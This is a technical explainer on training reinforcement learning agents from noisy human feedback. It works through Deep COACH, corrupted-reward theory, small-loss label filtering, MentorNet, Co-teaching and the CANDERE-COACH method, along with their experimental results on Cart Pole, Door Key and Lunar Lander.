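*CleanRM* (2026) describes the same unevenness in feedback on chatbot answers. People tend to agree when one answer ignores an explicit instruction, but their judgements vary when one answer is more practical and the other more empathetic. Plesner and colleagues found that even purely random errors, occurring at the same rate, can do different amounts of harm. One of their models reached a best score of 0.900 without noise. At 10% noise, its best score was 0.891 when errors reversed the scores of a whole group of programs together, and 0.864 when they affected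 programs one at a time. They ran the one-at-a-time version only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why re-using labels makes it worse

The calculations for symmetric noise assume that the agent keeps receiving new labels with new errors. An agent with a small feedback budget has to reuse old labels, and it repeats the error each time it reuses a wrong one. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors whenever the model returned to a problem, so the small losses they found at 30% noise may not apply to such an agent.

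Suppose that at θ = 0 the agent makes a good push to the right and gets a -1 by mistake. One update lowers the probability of pushing right from 0.50 to 0.38. If the agent replays the label twice more without importance weights, the probability falls to 0.25 and then to 0.13. Three fresh labels at a 40% noise rate would all be wrong only 6% of the time.

Early in training, a neural network offers some protection against wrong feedback, because labels for similar states act on the same parameters and the correct majority tends to outweigh the errors. But a large enough network can also learn exceptions for individual states. *CANOR COACH* (Li, 2024), the master's thesis that introduced an earlier version of the classifier method, describes how networks learn the easy patterns first and then gradually fit the wrong labels as well.

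The COACH update can make wrong feedback harm the policy faster. Once the policy correctly pushes right 95% of the time in some state, a correct +1 for pushing right has a gradient of only 0.05. A mistaken +1 for pushing left has a gradient of -0.95, so each replay of the mistake produces an update 19 times as large. Importance weights would make the two updates equal in size if the agent had originally chosen left and right equally often.

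A policy that is confident in the wrong action is also slow to recover. At θ = -3, the agent pushes left about 95% of the time, and a correct feedback of -1 for that action moves θ by only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at θ = 0. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change it. They therefore gave Deep COACH a term that discourages very confident policies.

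### Deep COACH without a filter

Li and colleagues measured how much wrong feedback harms the learned policy by training Deep COACH on symmetric noise at rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, without correcting any labels. A scripted trainer gave the feedback, and they ran each experiment ten times. In the unlimited condition, the trainer gave feedback until the end of training. In the limited condition, it could give at most 1,000 labels for Cart Pole, 500 for Door Key and 2,000 for Lunar Lander, according to Li's thesis. In Door Key, the agent has to find a key in a small grid world, unlock a door and reach a goal. In Lunar Lander, it has to land a spacecraft safely, and a return above 200 counts as success.

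- **Cart Pole:** With unlimited feedback, the agent learned more slowly as noise increased but still learned at 40%. With 1,000 labels, its performance deteriorated badly, and it even unlearned some of what it had learned.
- **Lunar Lander:** The pattern was similar. With unlimited feedback, the agent learned from noisy labels, though less well than from clean ones. With 2,000 labels, it eventually unlearned.
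- **Door Key:** At 40% noise, the return reached about 0.4 after 50,000 steps with unlimited feedback and settled around 0.2 with 500 labels. The drop looks milder here partly because even an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

Li and colleagues explain the unlimited results by the law of large numbers. If most labels are correct, they eventually outweigh the wrong ones. This is a good explanation for symmetric noise, the only kind they tested, but it wouldn't apply to a trainer who is usually wrong about particular states.

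The limited results fit the arithmetic above, in which 1,000 labels with 40% noise are worth about 40 clean ones. A shortage of information would explain why the agent learns little, but not why its performance rises and then falls. Performance probably falls because the agent keeps training on the same stored errors after the budget runs out.

Arumugam and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when people trained Deep COACH agents in Minecraft. A few updates from the replay buffer sometimes made an agent briefly forget what it had learned, but it usually recovered after a few more. Those agents had trainers who could respond to a lapse, whereas an agent that has used up its label budget gets no new corrections. One test would be to stop updating the policy when the last label arrives. If replayed errors cause the unlearning, performance should then stay level.

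### What no amount of feedback can fix

An agent that sees only the labels cannot tell whether most of them are right. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a theorem about this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. For example, standing in the shower might short-circuit a household robot's reward sensor and produce the maximum reading.

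The proof pairs each possible world, with true reward R, with another in which the true reward is 1 - R and the errors make the observed rewards identical to those in the first. In Cart Pole, for example, a trainer who wants the pole to stay up and labels every push correctly sends the agent the same labels as a trainer who wants the pole to fall but whose buttons are reversed.

The agent has to behave the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. If it earns 450 out of a possible 500 in one world, it earns 50 in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in. They prove that if any pattern of errors is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst agent's.

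That assumption is extreme, but an agent can also do badly in much easier worlds, where only a few states give false rewards, most states are good, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even an agent that accounts for possible false rewards can do almost as badly as possible, because it cannot find out which rewards are false. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its average regret can reach 99% of the maximum. This is again a worst case, in which the false reward is in the state the agent ranks highest.

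The (1 - 2p) calculation avoids these results by assuming that every label is more likely to be right than wrong. That assumption is itself extra information, and the agent can't get it from the labels. Everitt and colleagues identify other kinds of information that help:

- **Trusted situations.** The designers may be able to guarantee that feedback is correct in some places, such as the lab where they built the robot. If people there can also evaluate what the robot does elsewhere, it can learn the true reward for those states too.
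- **Several views of the same state.** If the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, and at most q of them give false information, a majority vote among more than 2q is always right. With two faulty sources, five are enough.
- **A limit on how common errors are.** If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent can choose at random among all the states with high observed rewards instead of going to the very best one. Everitt and colleagues call this *quantilisation*. In their simplest setting, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average regret is at most about 6% of the maximum.

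Majority voting works best against faults that depend on where the agent is, such as the sensor that fails in the shower. A trainer who misunderstands Cart Pole will give the same wrong answer wherever the agent is, so asking her five times doesn't help. A clean set, which is a small collection of careful evaluations by someone who understands the task, would help. It gives the agent reliable feedback, but only for the states and actions the set covers.

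## How is a classifier trained to find and correct bad feedback?

A classifier trained on a clean set can predict the right feedback for the thousands of states and actions that the set leaves out. If the classifier assigns a very low probability to the trainer's label, that label is probably wrong.

The idea comes from supervised learning, where researchers have long had to train image classifiers on badly labelled pictures. Li and colleagues adapted it to evaluative feedback in CANDERE-COACH.

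### Why a high loss marks a suspect label

A feedback classifier takes a state and an action and outputs a probability for each of the two labels. Its *loss* on a label measures how badly it predicted that label. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave:

loss = -ln P(label | s, a)

Suppose the classifier gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 for a push. If the trainer's label is +1, the loss is -ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. If the label is -1, the loss is -ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, about 22 times as large. The *small-loss rule* treats the labels with the lowest losses as correct and those with the highest as suspect. According to *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), this rule is still one of the most widely used ways to pick out correct labels.

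The rule would fail if the classifier had already memorised the wrong labels, because every loss would then be close to zero. A large network can memorise them, but this takes time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replaced 20% to 80% of the labels in two standard image collections with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. As the previous section explained, correct labels reinforce one another, whereas a network has to learn each random label separately.

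Some correct labels are also hard to learn, so a high loss is evidence of an error but not proof. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times from different starting points, each time for a single pass through correctly labelled data, and it got certain images wrong nearly every time.

Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) proved in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* that the ranking works under certain conditions. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on the correct label and, with two labels, that the trainer gets each kind right more than half the time. If a network then fits the noisy data as well as possible in the long run, correct +1s have lower losses than wrong +1s, and likewise for -1s.

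Under symmetric noise, the noise rate determines the gap between the losses on right and wrong labels. At a noise rate of 30%, the best-fitting network gives the right label a probability of 0.7, so the cross-entropy loss is 0.36 on right labels and 1.20 on wrong ones. At 40% the losses are 0.51 and 0.92, and at 50% they are equal.

A second theorem by Gui and colleagues covers classifiers that fit imperfectly, as all real ones do. For symmetric noise, it implies that the ranking stays correct if every predicted probability is within (1 - 2p)/2 of the ideal one. That allows an error of 0.2 at 30% noise and 0.1 at 40%. For a classifier trained only on correct labels, the ideal predictions are 0 and 1 and the allowed error grows to 0.5, which is a good reason to collect a clean training set.

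Without one, the rule can be weak. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested it on small two-layer classifiers that sorted medical images into eight classes, with 40% of the labels deliberately made wrong. Of the 39% of labels with the lowest losses, 95% were right when the errors were symmetric, but only 82% were right when the errors swapped conditions that look alike. In the second case, keeping about 60% of the labels, the share that was actually correct, left a set in which only 68% were right, so finding a few safe labels is much easier than dividing a whole batch correctly.

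### MentorNet and Co-teaching

Two methods for image classification influenced CANDERE-COACH. One of them, *MentorNet* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), trains a second network to set how much each training example counts. For each example, this network takes the image classifier's loss, the difference between that loss and a recent average, the label, and how far training has progressed, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1.

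MentorNet can learn these weights from a small set of examples whose true labels are known. Jiang and colleagues used 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 40% of the training labels randomised, accuracy rose from 69% to 89%. They then applied what MentorNet had learned to CIFAR-100, which has 100 different classes, and accuracy rose from 45% to 68%. So at least some of what MentorNet learned about wrong labels also applies to a new task.

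*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) needs no trusted labels. It trains two networks side by side on the same *minibatches*, small random samples of the data. Each network selects the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. At first the networks keep every example, because neither has had time to memorise wrong labels. Over the first ten passes through the data, the share they keep falls to one minus the noise rate.

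The exchange is meant to keep a network from training on its own mistakes. Han and colleagues compare it to classmates checking each other's exam papers. In their hardest CIFAR-10 test, they changed 45% of the labels in each class to one other class. Ordinary training reached 50% accuracy, a version of MentorNet without trusted labels 58%, and Co-teaching 73%.

CANDERE-COACH starts from trusted labels, as MentorNet can, and sets the share of labels to keep as Co-teaching does. But it has only one classifier, which chooses its own training data.

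### Drop it, give it less weight, or flip it

Before the policy update, a system can drop a suspect label, give it less weight, or replace it with its opposite. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that correct the update itself, which have their own section below.

Let q be the probability that a suspect label is wrong. As with symmetric noise, using the label unchanged gives an average signal of (1 - 2q)·f, where f is the correct label. Flipping the label reverses the sign of that signal, so it helps only when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.5, the label adds random scatter and no signal whether or not it is flipped, so it is best to drop it. A weight of 1 - 2q would cover all three options, since it runs from 1 (keep) for a label that is certainly right, through 0 (drop), to -1 (flip) for one that is certainly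 wrong.

When the classifier disagrees with the trainer, q is larger than 0.5 only if the classifier is confident enough. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the trainer's button flips 30% of labels at random. The classifier gives "approve" a probability of 0.9, but the label is -1. Either the push was good and the label is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, or the push was bad and the label is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The label is therefore wrong with probability 0.27/0.34 ≈ 79%, so flipping it will probably correct it.

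If the classifier gives "approve" a probability of only 0.6, the same calculation compares 0.18 with 0.28. The label then has a 39% chance of being wrong, so the agent should keep it, even though the classifier gives "approve" the higher probability. A label is equally likely to be right or wrong when the classifier gives the opposite label a probability of 1 - p. At 30% noise, this break-even point is 0.7, which corresponds to a loss of 1.20.

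This may partly explain why ranking by loss did better in Li's thesis than a simpler rule that uses only the labels that match the classifier's prediction. Li's own explanation is that a classifier trained on so few examples often predicts the wrong label, but its losses still indicate which labels are more likely to be right.

### Collecting the clean set

Li and colleagues build the clean set with a scripted expert. They choose some states, query the expert for the best action in each, and label that action +1 and every other action -1.

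The extra negative labels are free, and in tasks with many actions there are a lot of them. Lunar Lander has four actions (fire one of three engines, or do nothing). Door Key has seven, two of which have no use in the task. The clean-set sizes that the paper and the thesis report count only the original positive labels, so the classifier sees more data than they suggest:

| Task | Actions | Reported size | Labels after adding negatives | Share that are +1 |
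|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 20 to 40 | 40 to 80 | 50% |
| Door Key | 7 | 12 | 84 | 14% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 150 | 600 | 25% |

The shortcut works only if each state has exactly one right action. When the pole in Cart Pole is almost upright, pushing the cart either way may be fine, in which case the "clean" set will contain a -1 for a good action. Li makes the same assumption elsewhere in the thesis and says there that it often doesn't hold.

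Building a clean set this way also takes more skill, because a person has to name the best action rather than just approve or disapprove of what the agent did. A trusted -1 can't replace that answer in a task with more than two actions, because it doesn't identify which of the other actions is right.

The choice of states matters as much as the labels. For Cart Pole, Li and colleagues draw states uniformly from a fixed range, with pole angles up to 0.418 radians (24 degrees) either way. An episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, so the agent will never have to act in about half of these states.

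Uniform sampling would be much more wasteful in Lunar Lander, where most combinations of position, speed and angle never occur in flight. In Door Key, the state is an image, and random pixels would not show a possible room. For both tasks, the experimenters instead record an agent that takes the expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise. Its mistakes lead it into some of the bad situations that a learning agent will face early in training.

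### Pretraining the classifier

The classifier in these experiments has two layers of 64 units, while the policy network's layers have 1,024. In Cart Pole, the classifier is trained for 100 passes through the clean set with cross-entropy loss.

Cross-entropy is a poor fit for Door Key's clean set, in which six labels out of seven are -1. A classifier that always predicted disapproval would be right 86% of the time there and would have learned nothing about the task. For unbalanced sets Li and colleagues use *focal loss*, which *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced for systems that search images for objects and see far more background than objects. Writing P for the probability that the classifier gives to the label, it is

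focal loss = -α(label) · (1 - P)^γ · ln P

The weight α is larger for the rarer label. The factor (1 - P)^γ shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already predicts well, so training concentrates on the others. With γ = 2 and α = 1, focal loss reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.105 to 0.001 for a label with P = 0.9, and from 2.30 to 1.87 for one with P = 0.1. The loss on the harder example is then about 1,800 times the loss on the easier one, compared with 22 times under cross-entropy.

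Focal loss gives more weight to examples that are hard to predict, which is the opposite of the small-loss rule. On noisy data this emphasizes wrong labels, because they are among the hardest to predict. When Jiang and colleagues tried focal loss on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, accuracy was 65%, compared with 69% for ordinary training and 85% for a method that trained only on low-loss examples. CANDERE-COACH avoids this problem by using focal loss only for pretraining, when the labels are trusted, and cross-entropy for later updates.

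Correcting the balance of the clean set isn't enough, because the balance of correct labels changes during training. In Lunar Lander, a quarter of the clean labels are +1, but once the agent picks the expert's action 90% of the time, 90% of correct labels are +1. If the classifier still leans towards predicting disapproval, correct +1 labels will have high losses and look wrong. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports a similar failure, in which correct labels from some rare classes had higher losses than most wrong labels.

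Gui and colleagues recommend ranking examples separately for each label, by their loss averaged over many passes to smooth out fluctuations. CANDERE-COACH ranks the +1s and -1s together by their current loss.

### Filtering a minibatch

After pretraining, the agent starts to learn from the noisy trainer. CANDERE-COACH then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts. In Cart Pole, the trainer labels every tenth action until the budget runs out, and each label goes into the replay buffer with its state and action.
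2. The algorithm draws a minibatch from the buffer, and the classifier computes the loss on each label.
3. The algorithm sorts the labels by loss and keeps the lowest (1 - p) share unchanged.
4. Of the remaining labels, it flips those with the highest losses and drops the others. Li and colleagues call the flipping *active relabelling*.
5. The kept and flipped labels together update the policy, through the Deep COACH rule, and the classifier, through cross-entropy.

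Take a minibatch of ten labels at a noise rate of 30%. The algorithm keeps seven, and with a relabelling rate of 0.6 it flips two of the other three (1.8, rounded up). These might be the five labels with the highest losses:

| Classifier's probability of "approve" | Trainer's label | Loss | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | -1 | 0.43 | keeps it |
| 0.55 | -1 | 0.80 | keeps it |
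| 0.30 | +1 | 1.20 | drops it |
| 0.85 | -1 | 1.90 | flips it to +1 |
| 0.90 | -1 | 2.30 | flips it to +1 |

The second label is kept even though the classifier gives approval a slightly higher probability. The decision depends on how the label's loss ranks within the minibatch, not on a fixed loss threshold.

The real minibatches hold 256 labels. At 30% noise, the algorithm keeps 0.7 × 256 ≈ 179 and flags the other 77 as possibly wrong. It flips 0.6 × 77 ≈ 46 of those and drops the remaining 31.

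This calculation follows Li's thesis, which applies the relabelling rate to the suspected labels. The later paper's pseudocode applies it to the whole minibatch. At the published rate of 0.6, that would mean flipping 154 labels and keeping 179, although the minibatch has only 256. About 77 labels would therefore appear twice, once with the trainer's answer and once with the opposite. The thesis version is almost certainly the intended one.

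#### What the filter gains

How much this helps depends on how good the ranking is. Suppose 90% of the 179 kept labels are right and 85% of the 46 with the highest losses are wrong. The last column below shows the equivalent number of clean labels for each result, estimated with the (1 - 2p)² rule from the previous section.

| Treatment of the 77 suspects | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right | Worth in clean labels |
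|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 179 | 77 | 70% | 41 |
| Drop all of them | 161 | 18 | 90% | 114 |
| Flip 46, drop 31 | 200 | 25 | 89% | 136 |
| Flip all of them | 220 | 36 | 86% | 132 |

Most of the gain comes from removing the suspect labels. Flipping some of them adds a little more, because it corrects 39 labels and introduces only 7 new errors. The 31 labels in the middle are only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so flipping them too adds more random variation than useful information. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the rule assumes random errors, while the errors that remain after filtering are those that match the classifier's own mistakes.

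Relabelling does harm if the classifier is bad. If the ranking were no better than chance, only 30% of the flipped labels would have been wrong before the flip. The algorithm would correct about 14 wrong labels and make 32 right ones wrong, raising the noise rate from 30% to 38%. Dropping those labels instead would only have made the minibatch smaller.

The share of examples to keep is also a compromise. A minibatch of 256 contains about 77 wrong labels on average, typically give or take about seven. Dropping 77 examples from a minibatch with 84 wrong labels would leave seven of them in, even if the ranking were perfect. Keeping fewer examples can help. When Han and colleagues tested Co-teaching on images of handwritten digits with 45% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 88% to 98% when they dropped 1.25 times as many examples as the noise rate implied. At 1.5 times, accuracy fell to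 69%, probably because too little data was left.

#### Repeated decisions about the same label

The pseudocode draws a new minibatch at every step. In Cart Pole, with one label every ten steps and a budget of 1,000, the average label has gone through the filter about 2,560 times by the time the budget runs out. As the pseudocode is written, the flip changes only the copy in the minibatch, and the buffer still holds the trainer's answer. The algorithm can therefore flip a label early and leave it unchanged later, when the classifier has improved. A label near the boundary may also push the policy one way in one update and the other way in the next.

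Flipping a label also reverses its effect on earlier actions, even though the classifier scores only the action that the trainer labelled. In these experiments, the eligibility trace applies each label to the previous action at 35% strength, and to those before it at rapidly shrinking strengths.

### Why the classifier has to keep learning

The first version of CANOR COACH in Li's thesis used a fixed classifier and dropped all suspect feedback. Its weakness was *distribution shift*, the change in which states and actions the agent visits as its policy changes. In Lunar Lander, for example, the half-random pilot that supplied the clean set probably seldom reaches the landing pad slowly and upright, while a good agent should do so in most episodes. The classifier then has to classify feedback on the final moments of a landing after training on hardly any relevant examples.

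A small clean set can't prevent this. Even if we divide each of Cart Pole's four state variables into three ranges, there are 81 combinations, and a clean set of 30 states leaves most of them empty. Li points out that a set large enough to produce a perfect classifier would make the filter unnecessary, because the agent could learn the task from that set alone. A perfect feedback classifier would already be a policy, since the agent could take the action most likely to be approved, much as TAMER does. The filter is meant for cases where the classifier is too unreliable to choose actions but good enough to rank labels.

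The thesis therefore added *online training*, in which the classifier keeps learning from the labels that pass its own filter, and then active relabelling. CANDERE-COACH includes both. As the agent moves into new states, the trainer labels its behaviour there too. If most of those labels are right, the classifier can learn the pattern in the new states from them, just as an image network learns the correct majority of labels first.

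#### How its mistakes can reinforce themselves

The classifier can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose it wrongly gives "approve" a probability of 0.8 for a bad push. The trainer correctly answers -1, which has a loss of 1.61, and the algorithm flips it to +1. The classifier then trains on this +1, and its probability of approval rises, perhaps to 0.85. The next correct -1 has a loss of 1.90, so the algorithm is even more likely to flip it. Any mistaken +1 for the same push has a low loss and stays unchanged. The policy receives the same labels, so the agent also makes the bad push more often.

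Without relabelling, this loop would be weaker, because the algorithm would drop the correct -1s and only the trainer's mistaken +1s would reinforce the error. Relabelling changes the correct -1s to +1s, so they reinforce the error too.

Co-teaching's second network is meant to interrupt this kind of loop, and CANDERE-COACH has no equivalent. CANDERE-COACH's pseudocode also starts with an empty replay buffer and updates the classifier only on filtered minibatches, so the clean labels aren't used again after pretraining. In Cart Pole, the classifier's learning rate is ten times higher online than in pretraining, which helps it adapt but also lets it quickly lose its fit to the clean labels. Mixing some clean labels into every update would be an easy way to guard against this.

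Correct labels for similar states can counteract the loop by fixing a bad prediction. The algorithm also flips only the labels with the highest losses in each minibatch, so if the classifier is only mildly wrong about a correct label, the algorithm may keep or drop that label instead of flipping it. Whether these two effects are enough depends on how accurate the classifier is at the start and how noisy the labels are.

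### What the method assumes

CANDERE-COACH uses an estimate of the noise rate p to set how many labels to keep and how many to flip. Overestimating p can remove most of the filter's benefit. Suppose the true rate is 10%, the estimate is 30%, and the ranking is perfect. A minibatch of 256 contains about 26 wrong labels, but the algorithm flips 46, so it corrects all 26 and spoils 20 good ones. The resulting labels are 91% right, compared with 90% without a filter. Underestimating p does less damage. If the true rate is 40% and the estimate is 30%, a perfect ranking still raises the share of right labels from 60% to 89%. A later section covers how to estimate p from a person's feedback.

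The algorithm also needs the noise rate to stay constant. For the lenient trainer from the first section, the rate fell from 20% to 4% as the agent improved. With p fixed at 20%, the algorithm would still flip about 31 labels per minibatch when only about 10 were wrong, so it would damage the feedback most just as the agent was getting good.

Li and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric. The small-loss rule detects labels that break a pattern, as random flips do. But if a trainer repeatedly misjudges the same kind of push, her errors form a pattern themselves. The classifier may still catch them if the clean set includes similar pushes. Otherwise, online training will teach it to repeat them.

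Each state-action pair must also have one correct label. The classifier receives the state and the action, but not the agent's current policy or anything about its past. If a trainer raises her standards as the agent improves, the classifier has no input that reflects the agent's improvement, so it is likely to treat some of her labels as errors even if she meant all of them.

The published method works only with a discrete set of actions. In Cart Pole, labeling every action except the best one -1 is easy because there is only one other action. A steering wheel has infinitely many positions, and if 10 degrees is the best angle, 10.1 degrees is too close to it to deserve a -1. Li sees no fundamental obstacle to continuous actions but expects them to require a larger clean set.

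## How well does classifier correction work in experiments?

In simulations with random feedback errors, CANDERE-COACH beat Deep COACH at noise rates of 30% and 40% on all three tasks that Li and colleagues tried. It needed a large enough set of clean feedback, and in Lunar Lander at 40% noise its average score was still below the score for a successful landing. No human trainer took part, and the experiments don't show how well an agent would learn from the clean feedback alone.

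### How the tests worked

The tasks were again Cart Pole, Door Key and Lunar Lander, with the same scripted trainer and random label flips as in the tests of Deep COACH without a filter. Li and colleagues ran every experiment ten times and measured the return with the policy frozen. Their Cart Pole episodes could last 1,000 steps, twice Gymnasium's usual limit, so the maximum return was 1,000.

The CANDERE-COACH experiments compared the method with two versions of Deep COACH that had no filter but received as many clean labels as CANDERE-COACH did. One got clean feedback at the start of training, on whatever states and actions it visited. The other, called Deep COACH (Preload), began with the classifier's clean set in its replay buffer.

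Li and colleagues chose feedback budgets that were large enough for Deep COACH to solve the task with perfect feedback, but small enough that it might fail with noisy feedback. For Cart Pole they used 1,000 labels, because 750 were too few. These budgets make the test demanding, but they are also the conditions in which a filter can help most. With unlimited feedback, Deep COACH could learn Cart Pole even at 40% noise, and a filter with 30 clean states only helped it learn faster. With too few clean states, the filter made performance much worse.

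### Results by task

The table shows how many clean states each version had when it beat the baselines. "Fails" means it didn't beat them with the number of clean states in brackets.

| Task and noise rate | Fixed classifier, suspects dropped | With online training | With online training and relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 30% | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| Door Key, 30% | fails (12) | 12 | 12 |
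| Door Key, 40% | fails (12) | fails (12) | 12 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | fails (150) | fails (150) | 150 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | fails (150) | fails (150) | 150 |

The clean states are few compared with the feedback budgets. Cart Pole's 20 equal 2% of its 1,000 labels, and Door Key's 12 equal 2.4% of its 500.

The baselines are sometimes easy to beat, though. In Cart Pole at 40% noise, both baselines failed to learn. A fixed classifier with 30 clean states beat them, but it needed 40 clean states to reach the maximum return. The full method learned well at 30% noise and still learned at 40%, but its performance at 40% was unstable.

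In Door Key, the full method did best at both noise rates. Online training without relabelling beat the baselines at 30% noise, according to the paper's summary table and the text of Li's thesis, but the paper's main text describes its performance as almost the same as the baselines'.

Lunar Lander was the hardest task, and only the full method beat the baselines there. It did well at 30% noise, while neither baseline reached the success score of 200. At 40% noise, it still had the highest return but also ended below 200.

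At 20% noise, the advantage was much smaller in Cart Pole and Door Key, because Deep COACH (Preload) also performed well. In Lunar Lander, only the full method reached 200. Some of the human error rates described earlier are below 20%, such as 8.5% in the dog-and-rat game. A trainer that accurate may not need a filter on an easy task. The evidence for using one is stronger when the task is hard or the trainer is often wrong.

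### What each part of the method contributes

#### A fixed classifier gets worse as the agent learns

Li and colleagues measured how well filtering worked using the pure ratio, the share of correct labels among those used to update the policy. At 30% noise, an unfiltered minibatch has a pure ratio of 70%.

In Cart Pole, a fixed classifier trained on 25 clean states left the pure ratio at around 70%, no better than dropping labels at random. Larger clean sets raised the ratio to about 80% and 85%, but it then fell steadily as the agent moved into states those sets didn't cover. When the classifier was trained online, starting with only 25 clean states, the ratio rose during training and settled at about 95%.

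The last two columns below convert these results into the share of wrong labels removed and the value of a minibatch of 256 labels, using the (1 - 2p)² rule from earlier.

| Filter in Cart Pole at 30% noise | Pure ratio | Wrong labels removed | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0% | 41 |
| Fixed, 25 clean states | about 70% | 30% | 29 |
| Fixed, 30 clean states | up to 80% | 53% | 64 |
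| Fixed, 35 clean states | up to 85% | 65% | 88 |
| Online, 25 clean states | about 95% | 88% | 145 |

The smallest fixed classifier is worse than no filter because it discards 30% of the labels without making the rest more accurate. This fits Li's finding that a fixed classifier failed with 25 clean states but succeeded with 30. Someone who collects slightly too few clean labels can therefore get worse results than with no classifier.

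Online training helped less at 40% noise. The pure ratio fell and then fluctuated, and the agent needed 30 clean states instead of 25. The agent still did better than with a fixed classifier.

#### Why a 95% pure ratio can be misleading

A high pure ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier can distinguish good actions from bad ones. As the agent improves, most of the correct labels become +1, so a classifier that mostly predicts +1 (approval) will look accurate.

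Suppose the agent takes the expert's action 95% of the time and the noise rate is 30%. Out of 1,000 labels, 680 will be +1, of which 665 are right and 15 are wrong. The other 320 will be -1, of which 35 are right and 285 are wrong. A classifier that always favours approval gives every +1 a lower loss than every -1. If the filter keeps the 700 labels with the lowest loss, it keeps all 680 of the +1s and only 20 of the -1s. About 95% of the kept labels are then right, but the filter has dropped nearly all of the 35 correct criticisms, the only labels that could have shown the agent its remaining mistakes.

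The real classifier probably learned more than this, because the replay buffer also contains labels from when the agent made more mistakes. Separate pure ratios for the +1s and -1s, and the share of correct -1s that were kept, would show whether it did.

#### Relabelling makes the difference in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander at 30% noise, training the classifier online without relabelling did worse than using no filter. Li and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels getting into the classifier's training data, which made it a worse filter and in turn harmed the policy. With relabelling, the same clean set of 150 states was enough for the agent to do well.

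This improvement is larger than the worked example in the previous section would suggest. There, flipping some of the suspect labels instead of dropping them all made a minibatch worth only about a fifth more. That gain is useful, but it wouldn't normally turn a complete failure into a success.

One possible explanation is that relabelling keeps the classifier close to what it learned from the clean set. Training on flipped labels reinforces the classifier's existing predictions, which can entrench its mistakes but would help if it had learned well from the clean set. The published experiments don't test this explanation.

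The relabelling rate also needed tuning. It was 0.6 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 0.8 in Door Key, and Li describes the aim as testing relabelling with a "properly fine-tuned" rate. Experimenters can tune the rate by checking the environment's reward, but someone who uses human feedback because they have no reliable reward function would need another way to choose it.

#### Errors in the clean set

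In another Cart Pole experiment, Li and colleagues added errors to the clean set. The full method still performed well at noise rates of 10% and 20%, although not as well as with an error-free set. The version without relabelling no longer beat Deep COACH. At 30% noise, the full method also lost its advantage, according to Li's thesis.

The method still worked with a few mistakes in the trusted labels at lower noise rates, where a filter helps Deep COACH least, but it stopped working at 30% noise, where a filter would be more useful. Anyone using it with a poor trainer would still need careful labels from somebody else.

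#### The same filter with Deep TAMER

Li and colleagues also added the filter to Deep TAMER and called the result CANDERE-TAMER. In Cart Pole at 30% noise, CANDERE-TAMER learned successfully, while Deep TAMER did badly with or without preloaded clean labels. At 40% noise, CANDERE-TAMER still beat both versions of Deep TAMER but did much worse than at 30%.

They suggest that the filter could therefore be a "plug and play tool" for any method that learns from people. The experiment is encouraging, but it tests only one more algorithm, on the easiest of the three tasks. Preference learning would also need a different classifier, one that compares two recordings instead of judging one action.

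### Could the agent have learned from the clean set alone?

Li and colleagues do not report the most important comparison, which is with an agent that learns directly from the clean set. The set contains the expert's best action for each of its states, so the agent could treat it as a small collection of demonstrations to imitate and ignore the noisy trainer. Or it could use the pretrained classifier as its policy, taking the action with the highest predicted probability of approval.

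These baselines matter because noisy labels contain little information at high noise rates. The table below uses the (1 - 2p)² rule to estimate the number of clean labels equivalent to each noisy budget. The last column counts the clean labels after adding a -1 for every action the expert didn't choose.

| Task and noise rate | Noisy labels | Worth in clean labels | Labels in the clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
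| Cart Pole, 30% | 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Cart Pole, 40% | 1,000 | 40 | 50 |
| Door Key, 30% | 500 | 80 | 84 |
| Door Key, 40% | 500 | 20 | 84 |
| Lunar Lander, 30% | 5,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Lunar Lander, 40% | 5,000 | 200 | 600 |

At 40% noise, the clean set in every task has more labels than the number of clean labels the whole noisy budget is equivalent to. This comparison is rough. In Cart Pole, for example, the two labels for each state contain the same information, so the 50 clean labels are equivalent to about 25, and many of them are for states the agent never has to act in. Even so, much of the method's success at 40% noise could come from the clean set.

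A test in Li's thesis makes this more likely. In Cart Pole with 45% noise, an agent with a fixed classifier and 35 clean states performed well. By the same rule, 1,000 labels at that noise rate are worth only about 10 clean ones.

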